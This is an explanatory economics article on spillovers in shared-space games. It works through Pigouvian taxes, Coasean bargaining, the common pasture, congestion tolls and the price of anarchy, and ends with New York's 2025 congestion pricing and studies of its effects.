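# Taxes, property rights and bargaining as remedies for spillovers in shared-space games

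## Why do separate choices in a shared space go wrong?

A musician practising in a flat decides how long to play, and the sound disturbs the neighbour through the wall. Economists call the neighbour's loss an externality, or spillover, which is an effect of one person's choice on another's payoff that the chooser neither pays for nor is paid for. A payoff is what an outcome is worth to someone, measured here in money. Spillovers also arise on roads, where each extra car slows the rest, and on pastures, in swimming pools and in radio bands. All of these are shared-space games, in which players separately choose how to use a common space and each player's payoff depends on what the others do.

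The idea of spillovers goes back to the British economist Alfred Marshall, who wrote of "external economies" in 1890. His successor at Cambridge, Arthur Pigou, proposed in the 1920s that governments tax harmful spillovers and subsidise helpful ones. In 1960 Ronald Coase replied that the people concerned could settle the matter themselves if bargaining cost them nothing. Much of the later literature is about when each of them is right.

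### The musician and the neighbour

Suppose that h hours of playing are worth 12h − h² to the musician and harm the neighbour by h². The musician gains most from the first hours, and by the seventh, tiredness outweighs the pleasure. The neighbour barely minds a little music but finds each further hour worse than the one before.

| Hours played | Worth to the musician | Harm to the neighbour | Total |
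|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| 6 | 36 | 36 | 0 |

The musician, thinking only of the music, plays for six hours. That is the equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. (The neighbour has no choice to make in this simplest version, so the musician's decision settles everything.) The social optimum is the set of choices that makes the sum of all players' payoffs as large as possible, and it lies at three hours. One line of calculus gives both numbers:

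Musician alone: 12 − 2h = 0, so h = 6. Both together: 12 − 2h − 2h = 0, so h = 3.

The extra 2h in the second equation is the marginal external cost, the extra harm to others from one more unit of an activity. The musician ignores it, and so plays the sixth hour even though it adds only 1 to the musician's payoff and takes 11 from the neighbour's. At three hours, a little more playing would benefit the musician and harm the neighbour at the same rate, 6 an hour. The neighbour still suffers a harm of 9. Silence would remove that harm, but the musician would lose playing worth 27, and their combined payoff would be as low as at six hours.

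Moving from six hours to three lowers the musician's payoff by 9 and raises the neighbour's by 27. Because the musician loses, this is not by itself a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. It becomes one if the neighbour pays the musician between 9 and 27.

CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a chapter of a free online textbook, makes the same argument about an imaginary island where banana growers use a pesticide that kills fish. At a world price of $400 a ton, the growers produce 80,000 tons. The last ton adds almost nothing to their profit and costs the fishermen $275, so both groups could gain if the fishermen paid the growers to produce less. Such deals can benefit both groups until output falls to 38,000 tons, where the price equals the growers' marginal cost plus the fishermen's marginal loss.

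A payment of 10 leaves nearly all the gain from the shorter practice with the neighbour, and a payment of 26 leaves nearly all of it with the musician. Both are Pareto improvements, and the total is 18 either way. The sum of payoffs measures only size, so judging fairness requires another standard. Adding payoffs also assumes that they are quasilinear, meaning that each unit of money adds one unit of payoff and wealth does not change how much of the activity a person wants. CORE Econ calls this assumption questionable for air pollution, because richer people would probably give up more income for cleaner air. Without the assumption, there is no single efficient level of the activity, because it depends on how much money each side has.

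### The general condition

If the neighbour plays music as well, each enjoys their own and suffers the other's on the same terms. Six hours is still the best choice for each, whatever the other does, and both end with 36 − 36 = 0. If both played for three hours, each would have 27 − 9 = 18, a Pareto improvement that needs no payment. But neither can reach this outcome alone, because if one cuts to three hours while the other plays six, the one who cuts back ends with −9 and the other with 27. This kind of game is called a prisoners' dilemma, and CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* has a version with two farmers. Each gets 3 if both control pests gently and 2 if both use a pesticide. A farmer who sprays alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1.

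For n players, write xᵢ for player i's choice and uᵢ for player i's payoff. If nobody is at the limit of what they can choose, then for every player i:

Equilibrium: ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ = 0

Optimum: ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ + (the sum of ∂uⱼ/∂xᵢ over all other players j) = 0

Each player stops where their own marginal payoff is zero, but the optimum also counts the marginal effects on everyone else. At the equilibrium, a slight change by player i therefore changes the total only through its effects on the others. If those marginal effects sum to a negative number, a small cut by player i raises the total. This result covers only small changes. The conclusion that the best amount lies below the equilibrium amount, as 3 lies below 6, also requires the total to have a single peak. When players' choices also affect one another's marginal payoffs, the optimum may require some players to do more and others less.

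When the effects on others are positive overall, people do too little. Suppose a gardener's h hours of work are worth 12h − h² to the gardener and 4h to a neighbour who looks out over the flowers. The gardener stops at six hours, for a total of 60. The best amount is eight hours, where 12 − 2h + 4 = 0 and the total is 64. The gardener would be worse off working the last two hours and has no reason to do so without compensation. CORE Econ gives vaccination as another example, since it also protects people who might otherwise have caught the disease. In its irrigation example, every farmer benefits when one of them contributes to the project, but in equilibrium nobody contributes unless social norms or concern for the others move them. This is called free riding, which means leaving others to provide a benefit that one will enjoy anyway.

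Dubey (1983), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, proved that these examples are typical of games with smooth payoffs. In almost all such games, an equilibrium can be efficient only if at least one player's choice is at a corner of their set of choices, such as doing nothing or doing the maximum. This is because the players' first-order conditions already supply as many equations as there are choices to determine. Efficiency adds one more equation, and if it happens to hold, almost any slight change in payoffs makes it fail.

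In one of Dubey's illustrations, two players jointly place a point in a square. One sets its horizontal position and the other its vertical position, and each wants the point near their own favourite spot. Each player matches their coordinate to that spot, and the point usually lands off the straight line between the two favourites, although some place on that line would suit both players better. Dubey's result covers only changes in the players' choices, without payments between them.

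Separate choices can still be best for the pair at a corner, where someone has reached the limit of their available choices. If the musician has only two free hours, the musician will use both, and two hours is also best for the pair.

The theorem does not determine how much separate choices waste. The musician's six hours destroy the whole possible gain of 18. The loss is far smaller in an example from Ruffin (1996), *Externalities, Markets, and Government Policy*, in which a railway's sparks burn a farmer's crops. A railway that need not pay for the damage runs two trains a day and earns $150, and the farmer plants one field and keeps $30, for a total of $180. With one train and one field, the total would be $190.

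### Many users: the common pasture

The best-known shared-space game is the common pasture. In 1832 William Forster Lloyd, a political economist at Oxford, asked why cattle on English commons were "so puny and stunted" (quoted by Econlib, an online economics library). The biologist Garrett Hardin made the argument famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). A herder who adds one animal, he wrote, gains nearly its full value, +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 from extra overgrazing, because all the herders share that loss. Hardin concluded that each herder keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

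A worked model supports the overgrazing but not the absence of a limit. In *Understanding property rights through the lens of game theory*, a teaching text, two herders send x₁ and x₂ goats to a pasture, X in all. Each goat costs c and yields φ(X) kilograms of meat, which sells at price p, and φ falls as the pasture fills. The first herder adds goats until

pφ(X) + x₁pφ′(X) − c = 0.

The first term is the meat from one more goat, and the last is its cost. The middle term is negative because the extra goat reduces the weight of the herder's own other goats. The weight lost by the second herder's goats, x₂pφ′(X), does not appear. A single owner of both herds would count the loss on all X animals and keep fewer.

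The problem grows with the number of herders. Suppose each animal is worth 120 − X after costs, where X is the total number of animals. With n identical herders, each keeps 120/(n + 1) animals, so the total, 120n/(n + 1), rises with n.

| Herders | Animals in all | Worth of each animal | Total worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 11 | 110 | 10 | 1,100 |
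| 119 | 119 | 1 | 119 |

Two herders lose a ninth of the surplus the pasture could give, and 119 lose nearly all of it. The herd never passes 120, because beyond that point an animal costs more than it brings in. Open access, where anybody may bring animals, is the limiting case. There are so many users that none of them notices their own effect, and the whole surplus disappears. The model covers a single season, so it leaves out slower damage such as soil erosion, which would have to be the source of the ruin Hardin described.

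The grass and goats are the same in every row of the table. Extra goats thin the grass for the rest whoever owns them, but this crowding becomes an externality only when the goats have different owners. Without crowding, separate ownership would do no harm.

The result also depends on the herders having no rules among themselves. Hardin's pasture is a model of open access, and it describes village commons poorly because historical common land usually did have rules. CORE Econ describes the English commons as a system of governance that gave particular people rights to graze animals or gather wood. It also cites Elinor Ostrom's work on communities that have managed shared resources sustainably through norms and agreed rules.

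### Waste and mere transfers

Some effects on other people look like spillovers but waste nothing. Suppose a newcomer's bid for a flat in the musician's building raises rents there by 50 a month. The sitting tenants each lose 50 through a choice they had no part in, but their landlords gain the same amount, so the two cancel in the sum of marginal effects on others. Noise is different because nobody receives the 36 that the neighbour loses.

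Economists since Jacob Viner have called the first kind of effect pecuniary and the second technical, or technological. *A Tale of Two Externalities*, a column on Libertarianism.org, uses the distinction to argue that harm to third parties is necessary for this sort of market failure but does not prove one. The gains and losses from a price change cancel when the change is small and the market is competitive, because the last unit sold is then worth about what it costs to supply. They cancel only in total, so a rent rise can still hurt a poor tenant more than violin practice does, and the case for helping that tenant rests on fairness.

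Even a technical spillover may leave nothing to correct. The economics newsletter Knowledge Problem uses a term from James Buchanan and William Craig Stubblebine, who in 1962 called an externality Pareto-relevant when dealing with it would change what people do. If a passer-by who enjoys a garden pays the gardener $20 and the gardener plants more flowers, the spillover was relevant. If the gardener keeps the money and plants nothing, the payment only moves $20 between them. The neighbour's remaining harm of 9 at three hours of music is irrelevant in this sense, because the neighbour would pay just under 6 an hour for a little more quiet and the musician would want just over 6.

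### Three ways out

Any remedy has to internalise the spillovers, which means making players bear the effects of their choices on others. One way is a tax of the kind Pigou proposed, such as one on each hour of playing. Another is to let the two sides bargain, as Coase argued they would if negotiation and enforcement were free. Both could gain from a deal here, because the neighbour would gain 27 from the shorter practice and the musician would lose only 9. The third way is to change the property rights, by fencing the pasture, issuing tradable permits or putting everything under one owner. A company that owned both the banana plantations and the fisheries on CORE Econ's island would choose to produce 38,000 tons of bananas without any tax or negotiation.

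According to CORE Econ, which of these remedies works depends on how many people the spillover reaches, how easily anyone can measure it, and how practical it is to make people comply. The musician's case is easy in that it involves only two people, but measurement and compliance are harder because a contract between neighbours about noise is difficult to enforce.

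## How does a tax equal to the harm restore the best outcome?

The musician plays a sixth hour because the neighbour's loss of 11 costs the musician nothing. Pigou's remedy was to charge people for such harm. His *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) describes many activities that impose "uncharged disservices" on third parties. One landowner's game preserve fills the next landowner's fields with rabbits, a factory spoils a residential street, and motor cars wear out the roads. The sufferers have no contract with the person causing the harm, and so none to amend, which is why Pigou looked to the state for "bounties and taxes". He pointed to the special taxes on alcohol and to the British petrol duty, whose proceeds went to road upkeep. *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) quotes his claim that for each such industry there is "one rate of tax, which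 would have the optimum effect".

### Finding the rate

Let player i pay tᵢ for each unit of xᵢ. Player i now cares about uᵢ − tᵢxᵢ and stops where

∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ = tᵢ.

The social optimum requires

∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ = −(the sum of ∂uⱼ/∂xᵢ over all other players j).

The two conditions coincide if tᵢ equals the right-hand side of the second, measured at the optimum. That rate, player i's marginal external cost, is the Pigouvian tax. If each player's payoff after tax has a single peak, the optimum becomes an equilibrium, though it need not be the only one. When the effects on others are good, the formula gives a negative tax, called a Pigouvian subsidy. The gardener whose flowers are worth 4 to the neighbour for each hour of work should receive 4 an hour, and will then work eight hours, the optimum, instead of six.

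The musician's marginal external cost is 2h, which is 6 at the best level of three hours. With a tax of 6 an hour, the musician's payoff is 12h − h² − 6h, which peaks at h = 3.

| | Musician | Neighbour | Tax revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax, six hours | 36 | −36 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax of 6, three hours | 9 | −9 | 18 | 18 |

This assumes that the two do not also strike a private deal on top of the tax.

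The tax rate has to match the marginal harm at the optimum, not the marginal harm today. At six hours the neighbour loses 12 for each further hour, but a tax of 12 would stop the musician playing at all, which leaves the total at 0 again. In the banana example from CORE Econ, the marginal external cost is $105 a ton at the efficient output of 38,000 tons, less than the last of the 80,000 tons costs the fishermen. A tax of $105 leaves the growers $295 a ton, and at that price they choose to produce 38,000 tons. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, object that harm at the optimum is even harder to estimate than present harm, because nobody can observe it before the optimum is reached.

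The revenue of 18 is twice the harm of 9 because the tax charges every hour at the rate of harm in the last moment of playing. The three hours harm the neighbour by 1, 3 and 5, and the musician pays 6 for each. If every hour did the same harm, revenue would equal harm, and if later hours did less harm than earlier ones, revenue would fall short. The authority could instead charge the musician the harm itself, h². The musician would still play three hours but pay only 9. A single price per hour is simpler to run, but the choice between the two taxes affects whether anyone takes up music in the building at all.

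A tax also resolves the dilemma of the two musicians who disturb each other. At 6 an hour, playing three hours is best for each of them whatever the other does. But each then gains 27 from playing, loses 9 to the other's noise and pays 18 in tax, which leaves 0, the same as before the tax. The whole gain of 36 goes to the authority as tax revenue. If the authority gives each of them a fixed 18, both are better off. The refund has to be fixed in advance, because if the two split the revenue at the end, each would get back 3 of every 6 paid, would treat the tax as 3 an hour, and would play for four and a half hours.

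Sources that harm different people need different tax rates. Freeman (1984), in *Depletable Externalities and Pigouvian Taxation*, considers sulphur that falls from the air onto many people's land. If all firms' emissions mix before landing, every firm faces the same charge per ton, equal to the sum of the marginal damages to everyone underneath. If each firm's sulphur lands in its own pattern, each firm needs its own charge. A firm that can release its waste into the air, a river or a landfill needs a different charge for each.

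### Pigou's two roads

The 1920 edition of Pigou's book also describes two roads that join the same places. Cart drivers spread themselves between the roads until both are equally troublesome. Moving a few carts off the crowded road could still help the others on it a great deal, with little trouble to those who move, and Pigou proposed a tax on that road to make those few move.

Suppose the wide road always takes 60 minutes and the narrow one takes 60x minutes when a share x of the drivers uses it. As long as anybody is on the wide road, the narrow one is quicker, so in equilibrium everyone takes the narrow road and everyone needs 60 minutes. The average time for any split is

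60x² + 60(1 − x),

which is lowest at x = ½. Half the drivers then need 30 minutes and half need 60, for an average of 45. The marginal external cost is the number of drivers on the narrow road times the delay that one more imposes on each, x × 60, or 30 minutes at the optimum. With a toll worth 30 minutes, the narrow road costs 30 + 30 = 60 and the wide road 60, so nobody wants to switch.

The toll alone makes no driver better off. Each driver's travel time and toll together are worth 60 minutes, the same as the travel time before the toll, and the value of the time saved goes to the authority as revenue. If drivers value an hour at $20, the toll is $10, half of them pay it, and the authority collects an average of $5 per driver. When it pays $5 back to every driver, including those on the wide road, each driver's total cost falls from $20 to $15, which is worth 45 minutes. If a city instead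 spends the money on something its drivers do not want, traffic improves but no driver is better off, which may explain some of the hostility to tolls.

*Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) traces Pigou's paragraph on the roads to a dispute about whether competitive industries with rising costs produce too much. Pigou thought they did and used the roads to illustrate this, not as an example of a spillover. Frank Knight answered in 1924 that a private owner of the narrow road would charge the right toll without any tax. In the example above, an owner who charges a toll worth t minutes attracts a share 1 − t/60 of the drivers, so revenue is highest at t = 30. This toll matches the tax only because drivers can always take an uncongested free road, which limits what the owner can charge. Pigou dropped the road example from later editions.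 The transport economist A. A. Walters revived it in 1954 and suggested a licence for driving in central London between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. London introduced a charge almost exactly like this in 2003.

The rule carries over to networks of any size. Martin Beckmann, C. B. McGuire and Christopher Winsten showed in 1956 that each congested link needs a toll equal to its traffic times the extra delay that one more driver causes each of the others. An uncongested link needs no toll. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden note in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (2005) that charging every user for the congestion they cause removes the inefficiency of their separate choices.

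Building more road is a poor substitute for a toll. If the narrow road takes 120x minutes, half the drivers use it and everyone needs 60 minutes. Doubling its capacity reduces the time to 60x minutes, but then all the drivers move onto it and everyone still needs 60 minutes. McDonald calls this the Pigou–Knight–Downs paradox, partly after Anthony Downs, who described the pattern on rush-hour motorways in 1962. With the right toll in place, the same construction cuts the average time from 52.5 minutes to 45.

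### How bad can untolled traffic be?

The equilibrium average of 60 minutes is 4/3 of the optimal 45. This ratio, total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by total cost at the social optimum, is called the price of anarchy. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that it is at most 4/3 in any network where the delay on each road is a linear function of its traffic. Pigou's two roads reach this limit.

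The following proof is shorter than theirs. Suppose a road with traffic f takes af + b minutes, where a and b are not negative. Let E be the total time in equilibrium, with traffic f on each road, and O the total time at the optimum, with traffic g on each road.

1. In equilibrium nobody has a quicker route. If the drivers took the optimal routes at the equilibrium travel times, they would therefore save nothing, so E is at most the sum of g(af + b) over all roads.
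2. On each road, g(af + b) = g(ag + b) + ag(f − g). The product g(f − g) is never more than f²/4.
3. Adding up, E is at most O plus a quarter of the sum of af², and that sum is at most E. So E ≤ O + E/4, which means E ≤ (4/3)O.

In heavy traffic, delays on real roads grow faster than linearly, and the bound then fails. If the narrow road takes 60x⁴ minutes, everyone still needs 60 minutes in equilibrium, but the best possible average is about 28 minutes, so the ratio is about 2.15. The toll rises to the equivalent of 48 minutes, because at the best outcome drivers on the narrow road would need only 12 minutes instead of 60.

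*Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* presents another way to lower the ratio, by deliberately slowing some roads so that fewer people choose them. With linear delays, this brings the worst-case ratio below 4/3. A toll can do the same without the waste, because an authority can refund money but not lost time.

### Paying for restraint

Instead of taxing the musician, the authority could pay 6 for every hour short of six. One more hour of playing then costs the musician 6 in lost subsidy, exactly as it does under the tax, so the musician again plays three hours. But the musician ends with 27 + 18 = 45 under the subsidy, instead of 9 under the tax. That gap of 36 is the same however long the musician plays, so it doesn't affect the hours, though it does affect how many musicians there are.

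Suppose four musicians are thinking of moving into flats like this one, each next to a different neighbour, and that staying where they are is worth 10, 20, 30 and 40 to them.

| Policy | Payoff from moving in | Musicians who move in | Hours of music | Total, compared with nobody moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 3 | 18 | −60 |
| Subsidy of 6 per hour below six | 45 | 4 | 12 | −28 |
| Tax of 6 per hour | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
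| Tax of 6 per hour, fixed credit of 9 | 18 | 1 | 3 | 8 |

A musician who plays three hours adds 18 to the total, so only the one with an alternative worth 10 should come. The subsidy attracts all four. If it attracted seven, the neighbours would hear 21 hours of music, more than the 18 they hear with no policy. An authority could avoid this by paying only musicians who already lived there on some past date, but it would still have to raise the money, and Pigou recommended bounties provided that raising the funds did no damage.

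The tax by itself keeps out even the musician who should come, because it collects 18 for 9 of harm. A fixed credit of 9 corrects this, and so would charging the musician exactly the harm done. The overcharge matters when one source does all the harm to its victims. It shrinks when many small sources add to one total, as factories do to the smoke over a city, because the first and last tons from any one factory then do nearly the same harm. The economists Dennis Carlton and Glenn Loury argued that a tax alone will in general leave an industry with the wrong number of firms, and Robert Kohn defended the tax. The encyclopedia article *Pigovian tax* describes their disagreement, which is about whether harm depends only on the total amount of pollution or also on how many firms it comes from.

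### Why not pay the victims?

William Baumol argued in 1972 that, for efficiency, people who suffer a harm should receive no compensation that varies with their losses. The harm already gives the neighbour the right incentive to avoid it, and using the musician's tax to compensate the neighbour for those losses would remove that incentive.

Suppose the neighbour could move the study to the far side of the flat for 5 and hear nothing. Without compensation, the neighbour moves, because 5 is less than the harm of 9. The marginal external cost and the tax then fall to zero, the musician plays six hours, and the total is 36 − 5 = 31. If the neighbour receives 9 for the harm, there is no reason to move, and the total stays at 18. *Carbon Tax Policy* (2012), a post on the economics blog The Big Questions, describes a steel mill whose smoke soils a laundromat's washing. The laundromat could escape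 the smoke by moving for $6. It moves if the mill pays a tax to the government, because staying would mean $12 of damage, but it stays if the mill has to reimburse it.

Baumol made an exception for lump sums. A payment that stays the same whatever the neighbour does, such as 9 a day, does not change the neighbour's incentive to move the study. Deryugina and colleagues observe that this makes his point narrower than it looks. The authority may compensate people for reasons of fairness, so long as the amount does not depend on how much the recipient suffers.

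Economists then argued over which harms the rule covers. Baumol and Oates, in a 1975 textbook, exempted "depletable" harms, where whatever lands on one person leaves less for the rest, and held that victims of these harms should receive the same price per unit that the polluter pays. Freeman disagreed. Sulphur that falls on one field cannot fall on another, so it is depletable, but no farmer can decide how much of it to receive. A payment per pound received is therefore a fixed sum to the farmer, neither needed for efficiency nor harmful to it. (Paying for lost crops would be different, since the farmer can limit the loss by spreading lime.) Bird (1987) instead drew the line at whether victims can pass the harm on. If a landowner can push a load of rubbish onto the next plot, paying whoever keeps it is part of the efficient solution, because the payment persuades the person who minds least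 to take it. Baumol's rule still applies to noise and sulphur, which victims cannot pass on.

### When the marginal harm misleads

The derivation compared marginal benefit with marginal harm, and these can be equal at a point that isn't the best outcome. If the neighbour can leave for the library when the noise gets bad, at a cost of 10, the harm is h² up to 10 and stays at 10 however long the music lasts. At three hours the harm is 9, the neighbour stays home, and the total is 18, as before. At six hours the neighbour is in the library, and the total is 36 − 10 = 26. Both points satisfy the condition for an optimum. An authority that starts from three hours and a tax of 6 will find that the marginal harm is exactly 6 and see no reason to change the tax.

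If going out costs 20, the opposite mistake occurs. Six hours then give only 16, but an authority that arrives while the neighbour is at the library finds no marginal harm and levies no tax. Baumol and David Bradford showed in 1972 that strong enough harms always produce such cases, because a sufferer who can leave, or a firm that can shut down, can lose only so much.

The remedy is to compare total benefits and harms as well as marginal ones. Once the best point is known, a tax can keep the musician there. A tax of 6 an hour leads to three hours of playing, and no tax leads to six. But finding the best point requires knowing the harm at every level of activity, including levels nobody currently chooses.

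### Large users and monopolists

The toll of 30 minutes supposed that each driver is too small to notice their own effect on the traffic. If one haulage company owned every vehicle on Pigou's two roads, it would send half of them by the wide road of its own accord, because all the delay would fall on its own trucks. Its toll should be zero. With two equal companies, each counts the delay to its own trucks and ignores the delay to its rival's. Together they put two thirds of the traffic on the narrow road, and the average is 46⅔ minutes. The right toll counts only the harm to others:

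tᵢ = (X − xᵢ) × c′(X),

where X is all the traffic on the narrow road, xᵢ is company i's part of it, and c′(X) is the extra delay from one more vehicle. For two equal companies this is worth 15 minutes, half the toll for small drivers. Charging them the full 30 would drive too many trucks away, leave a third of the traffic on the narrow road, and bring the average back to 46⅔ minutes, exactly as bad as no toll.

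Economists have disagreed on this point for airports, where a hub airline's extra flight delays many of its own planes. Jan Brueckner argued in 2002 that an airline should pay only for the delay it causes other carriers, so an airline with half the flights would pay half the usual charge. Joseph Daniel's 1995 study of Minneapolis–St. Paul had suggested a higher charge, because the dominant airline there seemed to schedule its flights as though it were many small airlines.

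The two-road model shows how that could be rational. Suppose the narrow road takes 120x minutes, one haulier owns 30 per cent of the vehicles, and independent drivers own the rest. Independent drivers move onto the narrow road whenever it takes less than 60 minutes, so half of all traffic ends up there whatever the haulier does. Holding trucks back saves the haulier no time, so it should pay the full toll like everybody else. An airport therefore has to find out whether small carriers would fill any slot that the big airline gives up. If they would, giving the big airline a discount is a mistake.

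Size distorts the tax in another way when the polluter sells a product. James Buchanan pointed out in 1969 that a monopolist already produces too little, to keep the price up, so a tax on its pollution can make matters worse. Suppose buyers will pay 20 − q for the last of q units, and each unit costs 4 to make and causes 6 of harm. The best output is 10 units, which gives a total benefit of 50 after all costs. Competing firms would make 16 units, for a total benefit of 32, and a tax of 6 would bring them to 10 units. A single seller makes only 8 units, for a total of 48, and the tax cuts this to 5 units and a total of 37.5.

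The correct charge subtracts the monopolist's own restraint from the harm:

t = marginal external cost − q × (the fall in price from one more unit sold).

At 10 units the charge is 6 − 10 = −4, which is a subsidy to a polluter. With a dirtier product that does 12 of harm a unit, the best output is 4 and the charge is 12 − 4 = 8, still a tax but below the harm. Charging every seller a different rate would be politically difficult. Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann concluded from rough estimates in 1984 that the gains from controlling pollution are likely to be far larger than the losses from ignoring market power, so a single rate does little damage. Their reasoning is strongest where firms can cut pollution without cutting output, such as by fitting a filter to a chimney. In the example above, the only way to cut harm is to cut output, so Buchanan's objection applies in full.

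### Drivers who value time differently

So far, every driver has valued time equally. Suppose instead that half of the drivers on Pigou's roads value an hour at $30 and half at $10. At the optimum, the narrow road saves 30 minutes, which is worth $15 to the first group and $5 to the second, so any toll between those amounts leads only the first group to take the narrow road. This is better than the same split at random, because the time saved goes to those who value it most. At a toll of $10, drivers in the first group gain $5 each even without a refund, while the others gain nothing until they receive their share of the revenue.

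On larger networks, tolls can make congestion worse than having no tolls if they equal the marginal delay converted into money at a single value of time, and drivers differ in their sensitivity to tolls. This happens because on some networks the tolls move the wrong drivers. For any network with one origin and one destination, however, some set of charges produces the fastest overall routing, provided that every driver minds paying at least a little. The general proof shows only that such charges exist. They can be computed when drivers fall into a limited number of types and delays rise ever more steeply with traffic, but the authority must know how many drivers of each type there are and be able to charge on every road where the solution requires it.

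## What happens when a tax covers only part of the space?

Authorities can rarely charge on every road that needs a toll. *For Whom the Bridge Tolls*, a paper on road pricing, explains that exact tolls would require detailed information on each driver's route and emissions, as well as live traffic data. Collecting this with sensors usually costs too much, and people often reject satellite tracking over privacy. Many cities instead charge drivers to cross a cordon, a line drawn around the centre. Economists call such a toll second-best, meaning the best policy available when another problem can't be fixed, in this case free driving everywhere else.

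### A toll road beside a free one

Pigou's wide road took 60 minutes however many people used it, so drivers who moved onto it delayed nobody. Suppose instead that two identical roads join the same places and both slow down as they fill, so that a road with q cars takes q/10 minutes. The number of drivers is 660 − 10p, where p is the travel time plus the toll converted into minutes, so some people stay at home when p rises. The authority can charge a toll on only one road.

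| Toll, in minutes | Cars on tolled road | Cars on free road | Cost of a trip | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 220 | 22 | 9,680 |
| 6 | 180 | 240 | 24 | 9,900 |
| 13.2 | 132 | 264 | 26.4 | 9,583 |
| 16.5 on both roads | 165 | 165 | 33 | 10,890 |

The last column adds toll revenue to drivers' gains from their trips. A toll of 13.2 equals the marginal external cost on the tolled road, since one more car there delays 132 others by a tenth of a minute each. But the total is lower at this toll than with no toll, because the free road fills up.

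The best toll is 6. At that toll, one car fewer on the tolled road saves the other drivers there 18 minutes. But only half of the drivers who leave stay at home. The rest move to the free road, where each adds 24 minutes to the other drivers' total travel time. On average, each departure therefore saves other drivers 18 − ½ × 24 = 6 minutes. This toll achieves less than a fifth of the gain from charging on both roads.

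The general rule is

t = m + (the sum of eⱼmⱼ over all untolled roads j),

where m is the marginal external cost on the tolled road, mⱼ is the marginal external cost on road j, and eⱼ is the number of cars that leave road j for each car that leaves the tolled one. In the example e is −½. If nobody ever stayed at home, e would be −1, and the best toll on one of two identical roads would be zero. If the free road were much the more crowded of the two, the best toll could be negative, a payment for using the other.

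On a road that leads into the tolled area, e is positive, because a driver who gives up the trip is gone from both the approach road and the tolled area. If each such trip also causes 4 minutes of delay to other people on the approach road, the toll should be up to 4 minutes higher than the harm in the tolled area alone. The increase should be less than 4 minutes if other drivers fill some of the space.

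The rule also applies to untolled hours and untolled lanes. Cook and Li (2024), in *Value Pricing or Lexus Lanes?*, studied American highways with a toll lane beside free ones. Drivers who avoid the toll slow the free lanes, according to a passage in *Low Income Drivers Gain from Congestion Pricing* (2023) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Cook and Li weigh this against the value of having the choice, which can benefit even people who seldom pay for the fast lane.

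Some of the untolled roads around a cordon lead into it and others lead past it, so in theory traffic outside could get better or worse. In a 2024 survey of economists about New York's plan, 90 per cent agreed that it would substantially cut congestion in the target area, but most were unsure whether traffic just outside would grow.

### Manhattan south of 60th Street

Since 5 January 2025, New York has charged cars $9 a day to enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays and between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. at weekends. The toll is 75 per cent lower overnight. The $9 toll is due to rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031. Trucks and buses pay between $14.40 and $21.60. Drivers who keep to the highways along the two rivers pay nothing. The state expects the tolls to fund about $15 billion of work on subways, buses and commuter trains.

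The main study of the effects of New York's toll is *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025), which uses anonymous speed records from Google Maps. Comparing New York's speeds before and after the toll would be misleading because traffic sped up in most American cities early in 2025. The study instead uses a synthetic control, an estimate of how New York's traffic would have moved without the toll, based on Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore. Its variant of the method measures the ups and downs that the cities share and how closely New York followed them before January, then projects New York's speeds forward. The gap between projected and actual speeds is the estimated effect, assuming New York would have kept following the other cities as before.

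Speeds inside the zone rose by 11 per cent, with little effect on air quality, spending or the number of visitors. Traffic also sped up on roads outside the zone, especially those that drivers use to reach it.

The 11 per cent is lower than the first estimate. In March 2025, Cook and colleagues published an earlier version, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, in which they used data up to February and estimated the increase at 15 per cent. Average weekday speeds had risen from 8.2 to 9.7 miles an hour. Roads in the Bronx had slowed by 2.5 per cent, a sign of detours, but that slowdown disappeared with data up to June.

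### Eight seconds at a time

Most of the toll's gains went to people who do not pay it. Cook and colleagues show their calculations for private cars in draft slides, valuing an hour of a driver's time at $40.

| Per day | Trips into the zone | All other trips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trips | 274,000 | 27.3 million |
| Hours saved | 12,780 | 89,930 |
| Value of the time | $0.5 million | $3.6 million |
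| Tolls paid | $2.2 million | 0 |
| Net gain to drivers | −$1.7 million | $3.6 million |

A driver entering the zone saves under three minutes and pays an average of $7.90, so the toll is worth paying only for someone who values an hour at $169 or more. Drivers as a whole break even if they value an hour at $21. A revision after the March version put the break-even values at $153 for zone-bound drivers and at most $21 overall, with a total gain to drivers of at least $14.3 million a week, not counting any benefit from how the city uses the revenue. The latest version's abstract omits the dollar total but still concludes that the effects on unpriced trips dominate.

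The small change per trip adds up for two reasons. First, most people who drive to Manhattan spend part of the trip on roads that others use to go elsewhere, so each driver who stays away reduces traffic on those roads too. Second, delay rises steeply with traffic when a road is close to jamming. The Queensboro Bridge and the Holland Tunnel lost similar amounts of traffic, but speeds rose by over 5 miles an hour more on the bridge, which had been closer to jamming.

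The weakest part of this calculation is the estimated time saved on unpriced trips. Jalopnik, in *Manhattan's Congestion Pricing Also Slashed Drive Times In The Suburbs*, reports revised savings of about three minutes per trip into the zone and eight seconds per trip elsewhere, or 83,000 and at least 461,000 hours a week. With more than 27 million trips a day, a small error in the projected speeds would change the total by many hours. If the true saving outside the zone were half the estimate in the table, drivers as a group would roughly break even before any use of the revenue.

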